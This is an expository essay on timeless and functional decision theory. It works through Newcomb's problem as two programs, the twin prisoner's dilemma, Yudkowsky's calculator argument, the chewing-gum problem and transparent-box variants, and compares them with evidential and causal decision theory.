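# Timeless and functional decision theory, and predictors that analyse each other's source code

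## Newcomb's problem when the predictor can read the agent's program

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are two accounts of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed TDT in 2010, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under both theories, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of the computation it runs, including wherever else someone copies, simulates or analyses that computation. This changes nothing for most everyday choices, but it matters when something in the agent's surroundings depends on a forecast of what the agent will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem.

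The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take either box B alone ("one-boxing") or both box A and box B ("two-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor, which may be a person or a program, forecasts the choice. It puts the million in box B if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this, and nothing it does now can change what is in box B.

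Philosophers have never agreed on the answer. In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes, 31.2% chose one, and the remaining 30% or so endorsed neither answer.

### The problem as two programs

Stories about the predictor tend to involve aliens or superhuman psychologists, and these are a distraction. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), replaced the whole scene with two short programs. One of them, `agent()`, returns a choice. The other, `world()`, calls the agent and returns the money. In a slightly expanded form:

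```
def world():
    forecast = agent()
    box_B = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    choice = agent()
    if choice == "one box":
        return box_B
    else:
        return box_B + 1000
```

The predictor, the line that begins with `forecast`, runs the agent's program early. Since `agent()` takes no input and contains no randomness, it returns the same thing on both calls, so the predictor is never wrong. An extra line that flips the forecast one time in a hundred would lower its accuracy to 99%.

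Slepnev also lets `agent()` read the source code of both programs, so the only things the agent doesn't know are those it has not yet worked out. A follow-up essay, *Controlling Constant Programs*, calls such programs "constant programs". They take no inputs, and their output is already determined before anyone runs them, but the agent still has to choose.

In the listing, it is easy to see that the forecast and the choice must agree, because both calls use the same name. A harder `world()` might contain a predictor with a different name and different source code that still always returns what `agent()` returns. In the discussion under his post, Slepnev replies that an agent able to prove the two programs equivalent will find the connection.

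### What the two standard theories recommend

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had chosen. The agent takes each act in turn, supposes that it has learnt that it performs that act, and works out how much money it should then expect. For one-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.99, which gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. For two-boxing the box is full with probability 0.01, which gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So an EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure at one point. This is a slip, and they have $990,000 for the same sum later on.)

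This holds only if the agent assigns one-boxing a nonzero probability. The probability of a full box given one-boxing is the probability of both divided by the probability of one-boxing, so it is undefined if the agent is already certain that it will two-box. EDT in its usual form then drops one-boxing from the comparison, and the agent two-boxes because it was certain that it would.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose physical effects are best, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Its defenders think an agent should not choose an act because learning of it would be good news. Yudkowsky and Soares, who agree on this point, give the example of someone who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you learnt that she had picked up the $1, you might well conclude that she had a good reason, perhaps a man nearby who is buying $1 bills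 for $1,000. But that is no reason for her to pick up the $1, which would just leave her poorer than taking the $100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls acts that are good news auspicious and acts that cause good outcomes efficacious.

Calculating with this idea requires a rule for what changes when the act changes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied one, called the do-operation. It uses a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. To suppose that a variable had taken some value, one cuts the arrows leading into it, sets the value, and recomputes everything downstream, leaving the rest unchanged. The 2009 essay *Decision theory* gives the example of a beach, where the season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come. To evaluate the claim that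 more people would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, one keeps the day as Wednesday, sets the weather to sunny, and recomputes the number of people. The season stays the same, even though a sunny day would ordinarily be some evidence of summer.

With $V$ for the agent's payoff, a CDT agent picks the act $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{Act}=a)\big),$$

and an EDT agent maximises the same expression without the $do$.

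In Newcomb's problem the agent's disposition causes both its act and the forecast, and the forecast determines what is in box B. Intervening on the act removes the causal arrow from the disposition to the act, so the probability $p$ that the box is full stays the same. One-boxing is then worth $p$ × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $p$ × $1,001,000 + (1 − $p$) × $1,000, which equals $p$ × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of $p$, so the agent does not need to know $p$. In the listing, the agent varies `choice` and holds `forecast` fixed.

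A predictor can also follow this reasoning, so it leaves the box empty and the CDT agent usually gets $1,000. Causal decision theorists know this, but most still recommend taking both boxes, even if the predictor is certain to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that someone who takes one box and finds the million in it would still have done better by taking both.

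### The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies

One might hope that all this is an artefact of a strange story about boxes. It is not. Consider a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a perfect psychological twin, in separate rooms, with no communication. Each can cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons in the same way. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares choose, a single table serves for both problems:

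| The agent's act | Twin cooperates / predictor expected one-boxing | Twin defects / predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect / take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent defects because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin defects too, so each gets $1,000. EDT agents cooperate because an agent's own cooperation is strong evidence that its twin cooperates, and each gets $1,000,000.

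Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the numbers do not match merely because of how someone chose them. He redescribed the dilemma so that defecting means taking a thousand dollars on offer, and each prisoner receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Each prisoner can then take or leave a thousand, and may also receive a million, but nothing he does can affect whether he receives the million. Newcomb's problem shares these two features, but the agent receives the million if and only if someone predicts that he will leave his thousand.

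Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. The prediction does not have to come before the choice, because all that matters is that the agent cannot influence it. No one has to believe the prediction either, since a machine could run a process that would justify one and pay out on the result. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament and see what it does. The replica could be a body copied atom by atom, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could also be another person in the same predicament, such as the agent's fellow prisoner.

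The twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a predictor, but unlike Newcomb's predictor, it has a stake in the outcome. Lewis's argument does not depend on that difference, since each prisoner's choice matters to the other only because it determines whether the other gets the million.

The argument implies that the two answers should match, but not which act is right. Lewis took the thousand in both cases, however alike the prisoners might be. Leslie (1991) accepted much the same considerations but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that if my exact double elsewhere in the universe must do whatever I do, then by throwing a stone I make sure that he throws one too. He called this "quasi-causing" and held that it is as good as real causation for getting things done. TDT and FDT are, in part, attempts to turn that idea into a rule one can calculate with.

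### Three ways to predict a program

We cannot tell how the predictor works from its record of 99% accuracy. The calculations above did not depend on its method, since EDT needs only the conditional probabilities and CDT needs only the fact that the act does not cause the forecast. The newer theories do depend on the method, so we distinguish three.

The predictor can run the agent's program, as in the listing. This is the purest form of Lewis's replica, and it gives the right answer for a deterministic program with the right inputs. The prediction takes at least as long as the agent's own run, and it never finishes if the agent doesn't. The agent also cannot tell whether its program is being run for `forecast` or for `choice`. An agent that notices this may decide to one-box on purely causal grounds, because it might be the run inside the predictor, in which case its output determines whether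 the box is filled.

Alternatively, the predictor can prove something about the program without running it. For example, an agent might search a billion cases for a counterexample to some conjecture, then return "one box" whether or not it has found one. Running it could take years, but anyone who reads the code can see within a minute that the search always ends and that both branches return the same thing. A proof can therefore be much faster than a run, but the predictor may not find one, and one may not exist. The agent can use proofs too. Slepnev's agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns this, then `world()` returns that", and returns the action paired with the largest payoff it finds.

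Lastly, the predictor can rely on rough resemblance or past behaviour. EDT and CDT can disagree even if its forecasts are only slightly more accurate than chance. Let $a$ be the probability that the forecast is right given that the agent takes both boxes, and $b$ the probability that it is right given that the agent takes one. EDT favours one-boxing when $b$ × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − $a$) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which means $a + b$ must exceed 1.001. Lewis stated this condition as an average of $a$ and $b$ above 0.5005. A fellow prisoner who is only slightly like the agent could meet it.

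It is much less clear that a forecast depends on the agent's reasoning in any interesting sense when the predictor looks only at a trait that correlates with the choice. A reader's comment under *Decision theory* describes a predictor that looks only at the colour of a dot on your forehead. A red dot has always gone with a mental defect that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot with a working brain. The forecasts are very accurate, but if you have a blue dot, deciding to one-box gains you nothing, because the predictor never examined your reasoning. The commenter thought two-boxing was plainly right here, and suggested that people who favour two-boxing in the original problem have something like this predictor in mind. I think this plausibly explains at least some of the disagreement.

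### Self-reference and its limits

Later arguments lean on two facts about programs, and the first is that a program can contain its own source code. This looks impossible, since the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on. The way out is to store a template with a gap in it, and fill the gap with the template. In Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Running these two lines prints exactly these two lines. Programmers call this technique quining. A program can use its own text in any computation, not just to print it. By the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, whatever a program can compute from a program text and an input, some program can compute from its own text and that input. An agent can therefore read its own code and reason about it without paradox. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this, and add that an agent can have a name for its own output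 before it knows what that output is.

No program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose `halts(P)` always returned the correct answer. Then a program `contrary` could obtain its own source by quining, run `halts` on it, and loop forever if the answer is "halts" or stop if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

This rules out a universal method, but not methods that work in many particular cases. Slepnev's 2010 agent always halts because it only searches for proofs up to a certain length. His *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) removes this limit by giving the agent an imaginary device that answers halting questions correctly. UDT is updateless decision theory, a relative of TDT due to Wei Dai. The agent can find out whether a proof exists by asking the device whether an unlimited search for it would halt. However,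 nobody could run this agent on a real computer.

### What the agent may suppose

An agent that can read both programs in the listing has to compare returning "one box" with returning "two boxes". Its code already determines which it will return, so one of the two suppositions is logically false. A CDT agent varies `choice` and holds `forecast` fixed, which means supposing that the same function, which takes no inputs, returns different values on two lines of the same program. An EDT agent lets the two vary together, but has nothing to compare once it has worked out what it will do. What may an agent suppose about the forecast when it considers acting differently? And if it can compute the forecast from the predictor's code before it chooses, what should it do with the result?

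## Timeless decision theory: choosing the output of a computation

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposes that an agent considering a different action should suppose that its computation has a different output, and then change everything that depends on that output, including the forecast. To calculate this way, the agent needs a causal diagram with a node for the output of a computation, alongside the boxes and the predictor. Yudkowsky thinks causal diagrams need such nodes even when there are no predictors or choices, and he argues for this using an example with two calculators.

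### Two calculators

Causal diagrams rest on an assumption called the Markov condition. If neither of two events causes the other, then once you know the state of all their common causes, learning how one turned out should give you no further information about the other.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with dice. Someone rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, and sends one slip to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. In each place, someone rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. If you haven't seen the number, the two sums are correlated for you. A sum of 10 in Mongolia means that the slip shows at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. Once you know the number on the slips, you learn nothing more about the Neptune sum from the Mongolia sum.

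The next example replaces the slips with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to compute 678 × 987 and display the answer. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected every transistor in both and know that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but someone trustworthy tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. So you give each calculator a 50% probability of showing 669186.

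The two displays will agree, so the probability that both show 669186 is 50%. Applying the Markov condition wrongly gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, because it implies that the displays are independent, given that you know the complete physical state of both machines.

Assuming independence would cost you money. It would lead you to value a bet that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 at $25, but that bet can never pay, so it is worthless. A bet that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 *or* Neptune shows 669168 is certain to pay, so it is worth buying for $2. If you assumed independence, you would put its chance of paying at 75%, value it at about $1.58, and turn it down.

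Yudkowsky's repair is to add a node $O_P$ for the output of the abstract computation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display, $O_M$ and $O_N$. The probability that both displays show a number $x$ is then

$$P(O_M=x,\,O_N=x)=\sum_{r}P(O_P=r)\,P(O_M=x\mid O_P=r)\,P(O_N=x\mid O_P=r).$$

With $x$ = 669186 this gives 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 0.5, the correct value. A node for the factory that made the calculators could not give this result, because the factory affects what they display only through their state when they left it, and you already know that state.

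The new node also allows for faulty machines. In Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), calculators compute 123 × 456 using transistors that occasionally make errors. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, you would conclude that the product is probably 56,088 and that the third made an error. People ordinarily reason this way from several noisy effects to a common cause.

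Yudkowsky argues that it makes sense to give the product a probability, though some statisticians would object because the product is a fixed number. In his view, a probability measures someone's ignorance, and anyone who has to act on their ignorance needs a number for it. He offers a choice between being shot if the product is 669186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person takes the gamble on the product, and so treats the chance of 669186 as lower than 15 in 16. More choices of this kind would narrow the figure down to about 50%.

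Using the node assumes only that uncertainty about a product behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. It does not require abstract computations to exist somewhere and act on calculators. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would not need the node, because it would already know the product.

I think the argument shows that an ordinary causal diagram leaves something out, but I am less sure that an extra node is the best remedy. One could also conclude that ordinary diagrams suit only reasoners who have no uncertainty about arithmetic, and Yudkowsky comes close to saying so when he discusses less exact predictors. The argument also concerns only belief. As he points out, a person can use diagrams with the extra node to work out probabilities and still reject his rule for choosing.

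### The same algorithm, but different inputs

In programming, an algorithm is a template whose output can vary with its input. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm. Setting X to 987 and entering 678 gives a fully specified computation, 678 × 987, which has only one output. The calculators agree because they run the same computation. If someone had typed 679 into one of them, both would still multiply by 987, but their displays would differ.

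The distinction matters for copies of an agent, because two copies that receive different inputs run the same algorithm but different computations, and so may return different answers. (The `agent()` in the earlier listing takes no input, so it was already a computation.) Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. Andy makes his choice in a room with green walls, but the predictor simulates him in a room with blue walls, so the two are, strictly speaking, different computations.

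If Andy doesn't know that green marks the real room, the colour will almost certainly not affect his choice. The predictor might simulate him in a million rooms of every colour except green, find that 99.9% of the copies take one box, and predict with 99.9% confidence that he will do the same. But if he does know, he could one-box in every other room and two-box in the green one, which would make the simulations useless.

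### The decision procedure

For Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings exactly at 7 a.m. It runs the copy and fills box B if the copy takes one box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. Both of them hear the same recorded announcement that the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty. The diagram has these arrows:

```
Andy at 7 a.m.                -->  simulated Andy
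Andy at 7 a.m.                -->  Andy at 8 a.m.
output of Andy's computation  -->  simulated Andy
output of Andy's computation  -->  Andy at 8 a.m.
simulated Andy                -->  contents of box B
contents of box B             -->  payoff
Andy at 8 a.m.                -->  payoff
```

As with the calculators, someone who knows everything about Andy at 7 a.m. but hasn't worked out what he will do should still treat the two later choices as dependent. An observer who is 60% confident that Andy will take one box should be 60% confident that box B is full, and the same applies to Andy if he is guessing his own choice.

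Under TDT, an agent goes through the possible outputs of the very computation it is running. For each one, it works out the expected utility of the world in which the computation returns that output, and it then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is

$$\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{o} U(o)\;P\big(\text{this computation yields } a\ \Box\!\!\rightarrow\ o \mid \text{rest of universe}\big).$$

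Here $U(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$. The boxed arrow stands for the do-operation, which cuts the node on its left off from its causes. CDT applies this operation to the physical act, so the simulation does not change. TDT applies it to the output of the computation, and both the act and the simulation depend on that output. "This computation" refers to the formula itself, which is possible because a program can contain its own source code.

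On Newcomb's problem, Andy reasons as follows:

1. He takes as given what he knows about his own starting state, including his code and his preferences, and about how the predictor works.
2. He sets the output to "one box". The simulated Andy then takes one box, the predictor fills box B, and Andy takes only that box at 8 a.m. He gets $1,000,000.
3. He sets the output to "two boxes". The simulated Andy then takes both, the predictor leaves box B empty, and Andy takes both boxes at 8 a.m. He gets $1,000.
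4. He returns "one box". The simulated Andy has already been through the same steps and returned the same thing, so the million is there.

The $1,001,000 that tempts a CDT agent is not a possible outcome, because it would require the simulated Andy to take one box while the real Andy takes two.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) uses an example to explain why the output should be cut off from its own causes. An agent has several numbered actions, each worth its own number. Having already valued action 7 at 7, it considers action 6 and thinks: "I always choose the best action, and I know of one worth 7. So if I choose action 6, it must be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, but action 6 is worth 6. An agent that sets its output by the do-operation avoids this mistake because it draws no conclusions about what led to that output.

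The 2010 paper describes the procedure only informally. Yudkowsky postpones the formal version because he wants to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. Roughly, this is the idea that an act should still look best once you have decided on it.

Yudkowsky also objects that CDT makes an agent treat himself as a special case for no good reason. Suppose that Bob, a causal decision theorist, watches a thousand games and sees the predictor get every one right. When the next player takes one box, Bob correctly infers that the box is full. But when his own turn comes, he switches to a different diagram, in which his choice has no connection with what is in the box.

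This can also cost Bob money if he hasn't yet worked out his own choice. Suppose the predictor has filled box B in 63 of 100 games, and Bob thinks there is a 63% chance that it is full. He now has a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100 that box B is full, returning $500 if it is. He expects the bet to earn 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he presses it. But the predictor foresaw that Bob would take both boxes and left box B empty, so he loses his $100.

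Yudkowsky acknowledges that a causal decision theorist can reply that the proper test of "what if I took one box?" is for an outside force that the predictor doesn't know about to press the one-box button for Bob. Bob would then find the box empty, as he expected. No experiment can decide between the two tests, because the dispute is about what would follow from a choice Bob doesn't make.

### Twins, and players who are not twins

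The same procedure leads the twins in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate. They have the same information, payoffs and way of reasoning, so we can treat them as running one computation, as long as small differences, such as the numbers on their cell doors, don't affect the result. One computation can't have two outputs, so the procedure excludes the outcomes in which only one twin defects. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, so the computation returns "cooperate". Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality.

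A TDT agent defects against a player who will defect whatever happens, because the agent's output then affects only its own move, and defecting gives it a higher payoff.

There are also games in which an agent does better by not using TDT. A reader's comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes one. You submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The TDT programs know what you have submitted, but each has an even chance of facing your program or another TDT program and cannot tell which.

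Suppose you submit a CDT program, which defects. A TDT program that cooperates gets 5 from another TDT program and 0 from yours, for an average of 2.5. If it defects, so does every other TDT program, and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and your program gets 6, whereas a TDT program in its place would get only 5. So even a TDT agent should submit a CDT program.

Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that TDT agents have no reason to wish for a different decision theory on problems where the payoff depends on the agent's decision and not on the algorithm behind it. Here the other programs respond to how the submitted program decides. He also wondered whether the TDT programs should defect whenever someone submits a CDT program, to discourage people from doing so, and he left open who moves first in such contests. His reply is correct, but the restriction is serious, because players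 who can read each other's source code have every reason to care about how the others decide.

### Solomon's problem: why a gene is not a predictor

In 1969, Nozick described cases in which a choice correlates with something else but nearly everyone would ignore the correlation, and he asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differed from them. Philosophers call such cases Solomon's problem, after a later version about King Solomon. They raise the question of whether a choice that can settle an earlier forecast can also settle anything else that correlates with it.

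Yudkowsky's version is about chewing gum. One study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew gum. The death rates are:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

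(The two studies don't quite fit together. No mixture of 89% and 8% gives 90%, and no mixture of 99% and 11% gives 10%. Nothing in the argument depends on this.)

Chewing gum protects people whether or not they have the gene. If $g$ is the probability that you have it, chewing lowers your risk of death by 0.10$g$ + 0.03(1 − $g$), which is between 3 and 10 percentage points. A CDT agent treats $g$ as unaffected by its choice, so it chews. A simple EDT agent notices that chewers usually have the gene, estimates its risk of death at about 89% if it chews and about 11% if it doesn't, and refuses the gum.

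A TDT agent chews gum, because the output of its computation does not affect whether it has the gene. In Yudkowsky's diagram, the gene affects the throat and also determines which computation a person runs. People without the gene run a computation E, which returns "avoid gum", and people with it run a computation X, which returns "chew gum". Yudkowsky has to invent such a population for the puzzle to work, because if everyone reasoned causally, everyone who had read the research would chew, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene.

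Suppose an agent runs X. If X returned "avoid gum", everyone else who runs X would avoid gum too, and 99% of them would die instead of 89%. The number of people with the gene would stay the same. An agent who reasons "if I didn't chew, I probably wouldn't have the gene" imagines changing its own choice while the other carriers keep chewing. This gives X two different outputs, the same mistake that Yudkowsky finds in CDT's treatment of Newcomb's problem.

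Another reason the choice is not new evidence about the gene is that an agent that knows its own starting state already knows it likes gum. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* points out that this preference is evidence of the gene before the agent decides anything. Some defenders of EDT make a similar argument, known as the tickle defence. But it requires the agent to be able to observe its own preferences, and Yudkowsky concedes that TDT as he formulated it does not cover agents that cannot.

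Yudkowsky uses a case he calls Newcomb's Soda to test whether people one-box only because a million dollars is so much more than a thousand. If so, they would also follow the correlation in Solomon's problem if the stakes were as lopsided. Researchers secretly give you one of two sodas, with equal probability. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drank it later receives $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla, and its drinkers receive nothing. You then choose an ice cream, and choosing vanilla earns you an extra $1,000. Of the people who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

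An EDT agent values chocolate at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so it eats chocolate. A TDT agent eats vanilla, because the researchers assigned the soda at random and eating vanilla doesn't change which soda it drank. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but here the TDT agent takes the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends. Three of them took one box, and all four chose vanilla, though one first said chocolate. The sample is small, but it suggests that these one-boxers were not simply following the correlation.

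He also answers Nozick without assuming TDT. Before the predictor makes its forecast, even a CDT agent would want to commit to taking one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same agent has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, since no commitment could change its genes.

### Predictors that do not run the agent

So far the predictor has run an exact copy of the agent. Yudkowsky considers two cheaper methods, and TDT treats them differently.

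The predictor may find a shortcut that is certain to give the same answer. As a schoolboy, Gauss found that the numbers from 1 to 100 total 5,050 without adding them one by one. Similarly, a predictor might remove the parts of Andy's computation that provably make no difference to his choice and run what remains. If Andy's computation returns "one box" exactly when the shorter one does, both must have the same probability of returning it, and a single node can stand for both outputs. Andy then reasons just as he did about an exact copy.

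A forecast that is only very likely to be right can't share a node with Andy's computation, because it sometimes differs from his choice. It can't have an unconnected node either, because the forecast and his choice would then be independent. Yudkowsky therefore draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and attaches the probability of each forecast given each output. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, Andy's expected payoffs are the same as an EDT agent's, so he takes one box.

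The arrow points from Andy to the predictor because changing Andy's computation would change the forecast, whereas a mistake by the predictor would not change Andy. Changing his computation would not change a forecast based only on the colour of a dot on his forehead, so there is no arrow to that forecast. That predictor is like the gene, and a TDT agent would take both boxes.

Andy may not know which kind of predictor he faces. Let $q$ be the probability that the forecast always matches the output of his computation, and suppose that otherwise the forecast is unrelated to that output. One-boxing then gains him $q$ × $1,000,000 and costs him $1,000, so he should take one box whenever $q$ is above 0.1%.

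Yudkowsky is not satisfied with the arrow and calls the reasoning behind it "somewhat ad-hoc". He suspects that the underlying problem is using Bayesian networks, the kind of diagram he draws, for uncertainty about mathematics. In a chain of physical causes, knowing the first event usually leaves some doubt about the last, and learning about the events in between can reduce that doubt. But in a chain of proofs, where A implies B, B implies C, and C implies D, anyone who knows A and can follow the steps already knows D. A network designed for physical causes has no natural way to represent this.

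*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists related gaps, including computations that depend on other computations and computations that reason about others without simulating them. In it, Yudkowsky estimated that TDT solves 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, if someone sets up the diagram correctly. This is usually easy in a philosophical puzzle, because the puzzle specifies what depends on what. An agent that has only the predictor's source code would have to work out the diagram itself, and TDT includes no general method for doing so.

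## Functional decision theory: what changes in the formula

FDT keeps the central step of TDT, in which the agent sets the output of a computation, whereas a CDT agent sets a physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares write this step as a formula and make the diagram an explicit input to it. They also change how an agent uses its observations. As a result, an FDT agent that can see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other takes only the million.

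### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. The name refers to the subjunctive mood, as in "if the function were to return something else, both systems would behave differently". Two calculators adding 6288 and 1048 both depend on the sum. An agent and a predictor with an accurate model of that agent both depend on the agent's decision function, which determines both the choice and the forecast.

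The two systems need not share any history. If humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe each discovered arithmetic, their calculators would still agree.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written a different number if the display had been different. A coincidence does not create subjunctive dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo are both pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

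The dependence can also be imperfect, as it is with faulty calculators or with a predictor whose model leaves something out.

When an FDT agent considers a different output, it holds fixed everything that does not subjunctively depend on that output, just as a CDT agent holds fixed everything that its act does not cause.

### The two formulas

Let $P$ be the agent's probabilities, $G$ a graph of what depends on what, $x$ the agent's observation and $V$ its payoff. A CDT agent chooses

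$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x\big),$$

and an FDT agent chooses

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big).$$

CDT uses a graph of causes and effects, and FDT adds nodes to it for the outputs of functions, including the agent's own decision function.

The formulas differ in which node the agent sets: its physical act in CDT, and the output of its decision function in FDT.

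The CDT and FDT formulas also differ in how they use the observation. The CDT formula conditions on $\text{Obs}=x$, so the agent discards every possibility in which it would have seen something else before it compares its acts. The FDT formula does not condition on the observation, and uses it only as one of the inputs that identify the node. An agent that sees $x$ sets the node for its output on $x$, but still counts the possibilities in which it would have seen something else.

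FDT appears on both sides of its own formula, which looks circular, as though the agent had to know its decision in order to reach it. The underlining removes the circle. On the left, $\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)$ is the action that the agent ends up choosing. On the right, the underlined expression is only the name of a node in the graph. The difference is easier to see in a program:

```
def FDT(P, G, x):
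    node = label("FDT", P, G, x)
    return max(actions, key=lambda a: expected_payoff(P, G, setting={node: a}))
```

The line that begins with `node` makes a label. If it called `FDT` instead, that call would call `FDT` again, and the program would never finish. The last line tries each action as the value of the node and returns the one with the highest expected payoff, so the program doesn't need the real value in advance. The label refers to $P$ and $G$, which contain the label, but quining handles this circularity just as it lets a program contain its own text.

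### Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes

In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent's graph has arrows from the output of its decision function to both its act and the forecast. Setting the output to "one box" makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and setting it to "two boxes" makes that probability 0.01. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the FDT agent takes one box. An EDT agent reaches the same figures.

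Unlike an EDT agent, an FDT agent can be certain that it will one-box and still work out what two-boxing would be worth, because it sets the value of a node instead of conditioning on an event.

An agent that is sure it will one-box is also 99% sure that the box is full, but this gives it no reason to take the extra $1,000 as well. It could take both boxes only if its decision function returned "two boxes", and according to its graph the forecast would then probably have been different too. The agent does not believe that a signal travels back in time to the predictor.

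### Transparent boxes

The philosopher Gary Drescher described a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if it expects the agent to take only box B on seeing that both boxes are full. Suppose the agent sees the million.

A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both. An EDT agent also takes both, unless it was already certain that it would take only one. A predictor can foresee this, so these agents nearly always find box B empty.

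The FDT agent's graph has separate nodes for the outputs of its decision function when it sees box B full and when it sees it empty. The forecast determines what the agent sees, and so which output determines its action. An agent that sees a full box sets the full-box output. Let $q$ be the probability it assigns to taking both boxes if it were to see box B empty.

If the output for a full box is "one box", the forecast is right 99% of the time and the agent gets $1,000,000. Otherwise it finds the box empty and gets $1,000 with probability $q$. In dollars, the expected payoff is

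$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times q \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}000 + 10q.$$

If the output is "two boxes", the predictor wrongly fills the box 1% of the time, and the agent gets $1,001,000. In the other 99% of cases it finds the box empty. The expected payoff is

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times q \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}010 + 990q.$$

One-boxing is better for every possible $q$. The best choice of $q$ is 1, because the predictor considers only how the agent would respond to a full box, so an agent that finds box B empty loses nothing by taking the $1,000. The values are then $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

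(The paper contains two slips here. It prints the 10,010 as "$110,00". It also writes the quantity to be maximised with the condition $\text{Obs}=\text{full}$ still attached, which the FDT formula does not have. With that condition, the values would be $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for two, and the agent would take both. The paper's own arithmetic leaves the condition out.)

So an agent that sees a million dollars in the box evaluates two-boxing by supposing that the box is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think it rational to take both boxes here. They reply by comparing the problem with one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind costs the agent the equivalent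 of $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent would have no reason to pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them both behind.

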